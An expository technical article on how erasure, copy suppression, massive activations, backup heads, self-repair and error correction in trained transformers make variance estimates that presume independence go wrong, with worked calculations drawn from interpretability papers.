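Large terms can also add up to something small even when no identity makes them cancel. For example, the sum of 100 independent terms, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, could be as large as 100, but its variance is 100, so its typical size is only 10. An estimate that presumes independence correctly predicts this statistical cancellation.

If the 100 terms are instead 50 such terms and their negatives, each term has the same mean and variance as before, so the estimate is still 100. But the terms cancel exactly, so the sum is 0 on every input. Partial cancellation also involves matched terms but leaves a remainder, which can matter. In the case where a component removes 90% of $c$, the remainder still accounts for half of the final variance of 2.

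The estimate is correct on average when the signs are random, however closely the terms are related. If a coin flip sets the sign of each term, each covariance is as likely to count positively as negatively, so the variance of the sum, averaged over the flips, is exactly the sum of the variances. In the 50 matched pairs, on average half would still cancel, with a variance of 0, and half would double, with a variance of 4, which gives an average of 2 per pair and 100 in total. Exact cancellation across many terms therefore depends on matching signs, which an identity or training can produce but coin flips almost never do.

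In an untrained network, the random weights keep the covariances between different neurons small, which makes it easier to estimate the covariances after the activation function. Wu and colleagues write the covariance of two neurons after the activation function as a series in powers of their covariance before it. For ReLU and an incoming covariance of $1/16$, the typical size at width 256, the first term of the series is within about 2% of the full answer (worked calculation, for incoming means of 0 and variances of 1). If two neurons receive exactly opposite inputs, $z$ and $-z$, the covariance is $-1$ and its powers don't shrink. The first term then gives $-0.25$, but the true covariance after ReLU is $-0.16$. An estimator that uses only the first term can therefore represent the cancellation between the inputs exactly and still get the covariance after ReLU wrong.

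Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as the sum of a random part and a structured part that training selected to lower the loss. Assuming independence would still be a sensible default for the random part, but they expect an estimator to need a record of how training went to find the structured part.

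## Cancellation measured in trained language models

A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In each layer, attention heads work in parallel, each adding information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, and then an MLP processes each token by itself. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so L0H2 is head 2 in layer 0.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer subtracts it. Space in the stream is also limited. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components free up space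 by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative, a role they called memory management. Their evidence was indirect. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads mostly attended to the current token and seemed to write back the negative of what they read. It is also possible that these components delete information only under certain conditions.

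Several groups have since measured this kind of cancellation in trained models, but none compared the true spread of a model's values with an estimate that presumes independence. The likely size of that estimate's error therefore has to be worked out from their cancellation figures.

### Heads that remove an earlier head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They ran it on 300 random samples of its training data and tracked how much of each component's output was still in the residual stream at later points. If $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the residual stream, their measure is

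$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if nothing is left of it.

For head L0H2, this ratio rises to about 1 when the head writes its output and stays there through layer 1. It falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they remove a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they remove less than 70%, and in another quarter they remove more than 112.8%, which leaves a component pointing in the opposite direction.

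To test whether the six heads' outputs opposed L0H2's only by coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to those heads. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal is a response to L0H2's output. The ratio still fell in later layers, which suggests that components there also contribute to the removal.

Erasure can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution, a common way to find what a component contributes to a prediction. This method multiplies the component's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, ignoring any layers in between, so it credits L0H2 with effects that later heads mostly undo. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples and calculated how much L0H2 and the six heads each contributed to the difference between the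 two logits. The correlation between the contributions was $-0.702$ and the slope of the line of best fit was $-0.613$, so on average the six heads removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

The correlation and the slope are enough to work out how wrong an estimate that presumes independence would be (worked calculation). Scale L0H2's contributions so that their variance is 1. The slope then gives a covariance of $-0.613$ with the contributions of the six heads, and the correlation gives the latter a variance of $(0.613/0.702)^2\approx0.76$. The true variance of the sum is

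$$1+0.76-2\times0.613\approx0.54,$$

and the estimate without the covariance is 1.76, a little over three times too high. In the exact cancellation of $c$ and $-c$, the estimate was 201 times too high. The error is much smaller here because about half the variance in the six heads' contributions has no linear relation to L0H2's.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts on which direct logit attribution is wrong. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method indicates that L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed 300 samples of unrelated text to L0H2 instead, its attribution stayed about the same, so the head can't have been using the sentence. Three other prompts gave the same result. Four other heads that the method ranked highly lost much of their attribution in the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

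L0H2 seems to add roughly the same amount in these directions whatever the text is. This constant part has no variance, so presuming independence causes no error in it. Covariances are needed only for the part that varies with the text. All these figures come from one head in one small model.

### A head that lowers the score of a predicted word

In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, attention head L10H7 suppresses a prediction only if the predicted word has already appeared in the text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it is already in the sentence. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

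McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most when given the direction that represents a predicted token, and in 95.7% of cases it was the predicted token. In ordinary text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

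They then kept the head's response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and kept only the part of each response that lowers that token's own logit. This reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's output probabilities, where 0% is the result of replacing the head's direct effect with its average. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only what it attends to preserved 95.2%.

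The 76.9% measures how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, not how much of a prediction the head removes, which is often modest. In one test, the model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. L10H7 and similar heads lower the logit of the correct name, but not enough to change the model's top prediction. The cancellation is therefore partial. It also depends on context, and McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

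Estimating the variance of a word's logit requires knowing whether a head acts in the same contexts as the layers it counteracts. In an example with invented figures, earlier layers raise the logit by 4 in 10% of contexts, and L10H7 lowers it by 2 in half of those contexts and in no others. The two contributions have variances of 1.44 and 0.19, so the variance of their sum would be 1.63 if they were independent, but it is actually 0.91. The estimate of 1.63 would be correct if the head acted just as often but independently of the earlier layers, even though each contribution would have the same mean and variance as before.

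It is unclear why training produces such heads. They may reduce overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads the model's probabilities more evenly and makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. But they caution that this effect may be incidental, and that the head may exist only to correct crude copying by earlier layers. If an earlier head stops predicting the word, L10H7 has nothing to suppress, which is one source of self-repair.

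### Very large values written early and removed late

The largest known cancellations in language models involve massive activations, a few very large values in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define them as values above 100 that are also around 1,000 or more times the median size. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values they examined at once were massive. The massive values always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

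The massive values appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30, near the end of the network. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how they appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. Each layer counts as two blocks, with attention odd and the MLP even, so block 4 is the MLP of the second layer. One or two early blocks add the massive values to the residual stream, and one or a few late blocks add values of matching size and opposite sign, which brings the stream back to its usual range. The blocks in between typically add values to the same dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive values.

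| Model | Total blocks | Blocks that write the values | Blocks that remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The MLPs in these models multiply pairs of numbers computed from the same input. In the blocks that write massive activations, the output in the affected dimensions is roughly a large constant times the square of the input's component along one direction. Few tokens have a large component along that direction, and those that do produce massive activations in all the affected dimensions together. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single entry of the MLP's input triggers the massive activations when it is large enough,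 or in some models small enough.

Any layer could remove the massive values sooner, but none does. According to *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), the weights of the later attention heads and MLPs hardly read these values, although every layer still adds something to them. Yet when Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's accuracy on a set of tests fell from 69% to 37%, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. These findings are compatible because every block first rescales its input to a fixed length, so a huge value in one dimension shrinks the values in all the others, even if the block ignores that dimension.

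Setting the values to their averages instead of zero did no noticeable harm, so the model uses them much like constants. As with L0H2, only their variation around the average can cause an error in the estimate. Across 100 texts, the largest of these values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary values had standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.6.

The size of the error depends on what the late blocks subtract (worked calculation). If they subtract exactly what the early block wrote in each text, the sum of the two contributions has no variance, but presuming independence gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times141\approx199$. If they subtract 2,556.8 every time, the estimate correctly gives a standard deviation of 141. The return to the usual range suggests that the late blocks match the variation fairly closely, since leftovers of around 141 would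 be noticeably outside that range.

### How common erasure is

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to, across all of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and $-1$ for opposite ones. They interpret a negative value as erasing what is already in the stream, a positive one as strengthening it, and zero as adding something new. The similarity is mostly positive for a short stretch near the start, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Around the middle the sign changes abruptly, and the later layers mostly strengthen what is there.

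Cosine similarity does not show how much a layer removes. A layer that subtracts 5% of the residual stream and does nothing else has a cosine of $-1$, the same as one that subtracts all of it. Csordás and colleagues add that when a layer erases one thing and writes another, this measure doesn't show what it writes. They also warn that the simple interpretation of the signs may not hold if a model stores many features in overlapping directions.

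They also tested how much layers depend on one another by skipping a layer and measuring how the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect than skipping one in the first half. This is weak evidence that independence is a better guess in the second half, since two layers can have no effect on each other and still be correlated if both respond to the same earlier information. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies similar cosine measures to Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and also finds that models underuse their depth, but it calls for better-validated measures.

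Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layers with each other instead of with the whole residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about $-0.2$, while layers further apart mostly wrote in perpendicular or similar directions. This comes close to a test of independence, because they compared the result with two baselines that treat neighbouring layers as independent. They note that the architecture violates this assumption, since each layer reads a residual stream that contains the previous layer's output. However, the baselines are for cosines, and no one used them to predict the spread of the model's values.

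Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers propose several possible features and that the next layer rejects the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, trace the cancellation to something less selective. They removed the previous layer's output from the input of the next MLP and measured how much the MLP's own output changed along that direction. This splits the next layer's output in that direction into three parts:

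$$\text{next layer's output}=A+C-D.$$

$A$ is what the attention heads write, $C$ is what the MLP would write without the previous layer's output, and $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes when that output is present. The two layers cancel on average when $D$ is larger than $A+C$.

Most of the damping comes from how the activation function treats negative inputs. In many current models, each neuron reads two numbers from the residual stream, passes one of them, the gate, through a function such as SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other. SiLU changes large positive numbers little, but it turns negative ones into small negative numbers instead of zero. A gate value of $-1$, for example, becomes about $-0.27$. A neuron with that gate value that writes in the same direction it reads, with weights of size 1, subtracts about 27% of what it read (worked calculation). Between 62%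 and 83% of gates are negative at any given token, and their combined effect slightly shrinks whatever the MLP reads. In all ten models with this design, most or all of the damping comes from neurons that write along the direction they read, when their gates are negative.

If the next layer were selectively removing particular outputs of the previous layer, it should damp those outputs more than similar vectors. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLP damped the same layer's output from a different token at least as much. They acknowledge that their test compares whole directions, so a layer could still selectively damp individual features.

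They also removed the cause by gradually setting the negative side of the gate function to zero as they continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average cosine between neighbouring layers went from $-0.184$ to $+0.021$, compared with $-0.170$ after the same extra training with an unchanged gate function. The altered model made worse predictions than the unaltered one. Llama-3.2-1B responded in the same way, though they trained that model only once. In OLMo-1B, they followed the damping through the original training run, where it grew from almost nothing to 0.30 while $C$ stayed fairly flat.

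Cancellation between neighbouring layers is weak compared with the erasure of L0H2, and it varies by model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtracted each layer's average output before computing cosines, so the cosines reflect only what an estimator that tracks means would miss. Across the layers they studied, the average cosine was between $-0.22$ and $-0.13$ in five of the ten models, only slightly negative in four, and positive in one.

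Even a weak correlation adds up over many layers. Take 20 layers whose outputs have equal variance, with a correlation of $-0.2$ between neighbours and none between other pairs (worked calculation). The variance of their sum is

$$20-2\times19\times0.2=12.4,$$

in units of one layer's variance. Presuming independence gives 20, which is about 60% too high. The same general shrinking applies to most of what an MLP reads, so an estimator might be able to allow for it from the weights, without advice about particular pairs of components.

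### Effects that gradients miss

Cancellation also makes it harder to find out which components matter. The direct test is activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Each component needs a separate run. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

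Attribution patching approximates activation patching with much less computation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This gives an estimate for every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use these estimates to rank components, then check the most promising ones by activation patching. A component whose estimated effect is close to zero ranks near the bottom and may go unchecked.

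A gradient-based estimate can miss an important component if the component's effects nearly cancel. The direct effect passes straight through the residual stream to the output, and the indirect effect goes through later layers. Suppose these effects are $+10$ and $-9$, for a total of 1. The gradient gives the direct effect correctly, but because later layers are not linear, it overstates the indirect effect by 11%, as $-10$. The estimated total is then 0, so the estimate misses the component completely. The same 11% error would matter little for a component with a single effect of 1.

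Kramár and colleagues reduce the problem with a method they call GradDrop. They recompute the estimates once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, then average the absolute values with a small scaling correction. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and blocking any other still gives 0. The scaled average is $10/11\approx0.91$, so the component is no longer hidden (worked calculation). GradDrop needs one additional backward pass per layer.

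To check whether cancellation caused the estimate to miss components, Kramár and colleagues compared the size of each component's direct effect with that of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35 and 12.2 for two of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means that the indirect effect offsets either about 92% or about 108% of the direct effect (worked calculation). A third corrected miss had no direct effect, so it must have another cause, perhaps indirect effects that cancel one another. Kramár and colleagues measured the estimate's errors against the results of activation patching, but the estimate relies on gradients and does not presume that activations are independent.

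## Redundant components and self-repair

When a network computes the same thing more than once, an estimate that presumes independence can be too wide or too narrow, depending on what later layers do with the copies. In the smallest case, two bits are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. Their XOR is always 0, but an estimator that tracks only each bit's probability and presumes independence predicts that the XOR is 1 with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

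Redundant copies of a signal usually differ slightly. Suppose several components each compute the same signal $s$ plus their own noise, where $s$ and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. Each copy then has variance 2. If a later layer subtracts one copy from another, $s$ cancels and the two noise terms give a variance of 2. Assuming the copies are independent gives 4, the sum of their variances. If a later layer instead averages four copies, $s$ is unchanged and the noise variance falls to 1/4, so the total variance is 1.25. Assuming independence gives only $4\times2/16=0.5$, because $s$ is counted as four unrelated signals.

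| Combination | True variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of two copies | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of two copies | 6 | 4 |
| Average of four copies | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Average of 100 copies | 1.01 | 0.02 |

The error is again much larger for rare events. If all the variables are Gaussian, the average of four copies exceeds 3 about once in 270 runs, but the estimate is about once in 90,000.

The copies share the signal, so only their noise can be independent, and even that may not be. Components that read the same noisy value from an earlier layer also share its noise. If the noise terms have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average of four copies rises to 1.625.

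Tracking the covariance of every pair of copies corrects all of these figures, but 100 copies have 4,950 pairs. If $s$ is a value in the network, the estimator can track the covariance of each copy with $s$ instead, which takes 100 numbers. Filling in the remaining covariances by maximum entropy then gives each pair a covariance of $1\times1/1=1$, which is correct when the noise terms are independent.

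### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers usually look for redundancy in trained networks by ablation. They remove a component's output, or replace it with an average or with its value on another input, and measure what changes. In self-repair, later components partly compensate for the ablation.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small chooses the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. Three attention heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend to the right name and raise its logit. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages over sentences that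 contain three unrelated names. To their surprise, the average difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads now had a direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. These heads differed in what they did before the ablation. Four behaved much like the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the repeated name from its first mention, and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. The model of a shared signal plus noise therefore fits at most the first four.

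The model probably has redundancy beyond these eight heads. Wang and colleagues assembled 26 heads into a circuit that reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablate all the other heads. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst sets left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference.

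Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the ablation on their own sentences. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups responded more strongly as more of the name movers were removed. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. That sum understates the damage because it presumes that the components don't interact.

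### How much of the loss later layers restore

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 32-layer version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one whole attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the drop in the predicted word's logit after the ablation with the layer's direct effect on that logit. In most layers the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break later ones.

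The phenomenon is named after the Hydra because removing one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. In the example prompts, attention layer 20 did most of this compensating. Many late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the predicted word, also lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the word was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed.

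Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

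Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, though it was seldom complete. The fraction restored varied so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda decline to give a single figure. For the same head, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole effect on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. The 70% for Chinchilla is therefore a fair summary of whole middle layers on factual prompts, but it does not reliably predict what happens to a given head on a given token.

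### Backups, erasure and rescaling

A high rate of self-repair does not by itself mean that a network computes anything twice. McGrath and colleagues show why with a toy model in which an input $u$ sets a component's value to $x=u$, and a later component adds $f$ to give the output $y=x+f$. In one version, the later component erases the earlier one's output, so $f=-x$. In the other it is a backup, which adds nothing as long as $x=u$ and supplies $u$ otherwise. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both versions, so this ablation can't tell them apart. But only erasure causes an error in an estimate that adds the variances of the two components (worked calculation, with a variance of 1 for $u$):

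| Later component | Intact output | Output with $x$ set to 0 | True variance (intact) | Estimate (intact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erases $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Backs up $x$ | $u$ | $u$ | 1 | 1 |

The same holds for partial self-repair. Suppose the later component either erases 70% of $x$ or is a backup that supplies 70% of $u$ when $x$ is missing. Ablation lowers the output by $0.3u$ in both cases, so both count as 70% self-repair. With erasure, the intact output is $0.3u$ and its variance is 0.09, but the estimate is $1+0.49=1.49$, nearly 17 times the true value. With the backup, the true variance and the estimate are both 1.

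A silent backup causes no error only if the estimator can determine that it is silent. Let $u$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and suppose that the estimator treats $x$ and $u$ as independent. Under that assumption they disagree half the time, as with the copied bits, so the estimator gives the backup a variance of 0.5 and the output a variance of 1.5 instead of 1. If the backup sometimes acts in the intact network, the estimator also needs its covariance with the main component. For example, if the main component adds 3 to a logit in 90% of contexts and the backup adds 3 in exactly the remaining 10%, the total never varies. Each contribution has a variance of 0.81, however, so adding the variances gives 1.62 instead of 0 (worked calculation).

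Chinchilla seems to contain both arrangements. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier attention layers, most of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that stopped erasing. If the toy model is a fair guide, assuming independence is less accurate for those late MLPs than for the attention layers that compensate for earlier ablations.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the erasure to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP and identified the neuron that compensated most for each token. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct word's logit, even though the MLP as a whole was raising it, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt.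 In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An estimator that tracked a short fixed list of neurons would therefore miss most of the compensation.

Some self-repair involves no later component at all. Before a transformer computes logits, it divides the final residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, because the outputs of different components tend to point partly the same way, and dividing by a smaller scale $S'$ enlarges everything that is left. If $D$ is the direct effect and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the change in the logit is

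$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

A 2% change in the scale can offset much of the effect of removing a head. For example, suppose a word has a logit of 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'=1.02$, removing the head changes the logit by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so rescaling alone restores 58% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank in about 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and in every case when they replaced it with zeros. Averaged over many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They also say that rescaling explains about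 30% of self-repair. That is a different quantity, because 30% of the direct effect is more than 30% of the repair if self-repair is incomplete.

Massive activations show that rescaling also affects the intact network. An estimator can't represent rescaling as a fixed covariance between two components, but it can use the covariances it tracks in the residual stream to compute how much the scale varies.

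### Do ablations create the effect?

During training, a network never runs with one head's output taken from an unrelated text and everything else from the current one. Rushing and Nanda warn that networks may respond erratically to such states, and that much apparent self-repair could be an uninteresting side effect. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but changed their minds partly because rescaling is so clearly an accident of the architecture. They recommend ablations that disturb the network less, such as substituting a value from other text instead of zero, or holding the scale fixed.

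It is also unclear why training would produce backups for damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would make backups useful.

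Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups in GPT-2 Small respond to damage in general. For every head other than the name movers, they measured how much removing it changes the model's output, first with the name movers in place and then without them. They ranked the heads by how much this effect increased, and scored the ranking by how often it puts one of the eight known backups above another head, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This ranking scored 0.94. The best ranking that used only the intact model, based on the GradDrop method described earlier, scored 0.67. They then repeated the test with other sets of three heads in place of the name movers, chosen from similar depths so that removing them did about as much damage and changed the output about as much. The average score was then 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

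When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed, about 80% of the backups' increase remained, so rescaling explains at most a small part of it. When they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensate in turn.

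These controls show that the response is specific and affects the output, but the ablated state is still unnatural. Rushing and Nanda provide more useful evidence about the intact model. They observed that, on more varied text, some of the backup heads move names without any ablation. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. In support of this, they found that the backups began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If this explanation is right, the backups do less in the intact model when the name movers do more, so their contributions have a negative covariance on ordinary text.

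It is unclear how far this extends. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, are not self-repaired. Gong and colleagues tested their ranking on induction heads and three other kinds of heads in GPT-2 Small. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads it selected filled in more of the missing behaviour than random heads did, but they did better than the next strongest induction heads, a simpler choice, in only five of the eight models.

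### Compensation that is present before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair after an ablation is mostly the release of existing opposition between components, rather than a reaction to damage. In their account, the components that seem to compensate for the ablated component already oppose it in the intact model. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the answer.

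They shifted the values of these core neurons by a measured dose $\lambda$ instead of deleting the neurons. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron keeps its value for the current statement, at $\lambda=-1$ it takes its value for the partner statement, and at $\lambda=0$ it sits halfway between. The dose that zero ablation delivers varies. If a neuron's value is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner, setting it to 0 gives a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and $+2$ on the false one, which doubles it. This variation may be one reason why measured self-repair is so noisy.

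Between $-1$ and 1, where a neuron's value stays within the range that the two statements produce, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Here $E$ is how much the component supports the correct answer, and a negative slope $\gamma$ means it counteracts the core neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one late neuron opposed the correct answer by about 2.1 in the intact model, summed over the two kinds of statement, and supported it by about 1.1 when the signal was fully reversed. The line for a dormant backup would instead stay flat up to some point and then rise.

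Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core neurons. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. They had picked directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at $\pm\tfrac12$ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve could have passed this test.

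Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the components checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because replacing a neuron's value with its partner's doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deletion does.

If these slopes are right, an estimator of the intact model has to account for them. The core neurons take different values on different statements, and the later components respond in proportion, so the contributions of the two groups covary even without ablation. The estimator would not need to include this covariance if the later components were backups that stayed silent in the intact model.

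Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the name-moving task in GPT-2 Small, shifting two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could test had a reliable negative slope, including several of the supposed backups. The slope of L10H7, the copy-suppression head, was $-0.89$, and the next steepest was $-0.13$. By this measure, L10H7 accounts for about 71% of the sum of the seven slopes (worked calculation), so most of the compensation comes from a head that suppresses predictions rather than from heads that take over the name movers' job. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gong and colleagues, who saw the backups' contribution triple. However, Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers completely, and heads that respond weakly within the normal range may respond more strongly beyond it.

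So far, the evidence for standing opposition comes only from one true-or-false task read at a single word and from ten heads in a small model. It does suggest how an estimator might find the pairs that matter. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to compare the direction in which each core neuron writes with the directions that later components read. Closer matches tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't reveal the sign of the slope, so an estimator would still have to work out whether each pair makes the output vary more or less than it would under independence.

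## Error correction between layers

In self-repair, later layers partly compensate for a large loss. A network can remove small errors almost completely if it restricts a value to a few fixed levels and passes it through a function that is flat near each level.

Suppose a value of 0 or 1 passes through 30 layers, and each layer adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing removes the noise, its standard deviation grows to $\sqrt{30}\times0.1\approx0.55$, and reading values above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0 gives the wrong bit about 18% of the time. If every layer instead ends with a threshold that outputs 1 for values above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the noise flips the bit only when it exceeds five standard deviations toward the other value. The chance of this is about 3 in 10 million per layer, or about 9 in a million over all 30 layers.

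Covariance propagation misses this because it treats the values as Gaussian. If the bit is 1 half the time, the noisy value has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $0.25+0.01=0.26$. A Gaussian with that mean and variance peaks at the threshold and has about 15% of its mass within 0.1 of it. The true share is about 3 in 100,000, because the value is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

The estimated mean and variance after the threshold are still correct, at 0.5 and 0.25, but the covariances are wrong. As with ReLU, the estimator multiplies each covariance by the function's average slope. For a threshold, this slope is the probability density at the jump, which is 0.78 for this Gaussian. The estimator applies this same factor to the covariances with the original bit and with the noise, while the actual threshold keeps practically all of the covariance with the bit and practically none of the covariance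 with the noise.

This mistake compounds with depth:

| Layers passed | Estimated correlation with the original bit | True correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.9999994 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.999994 |
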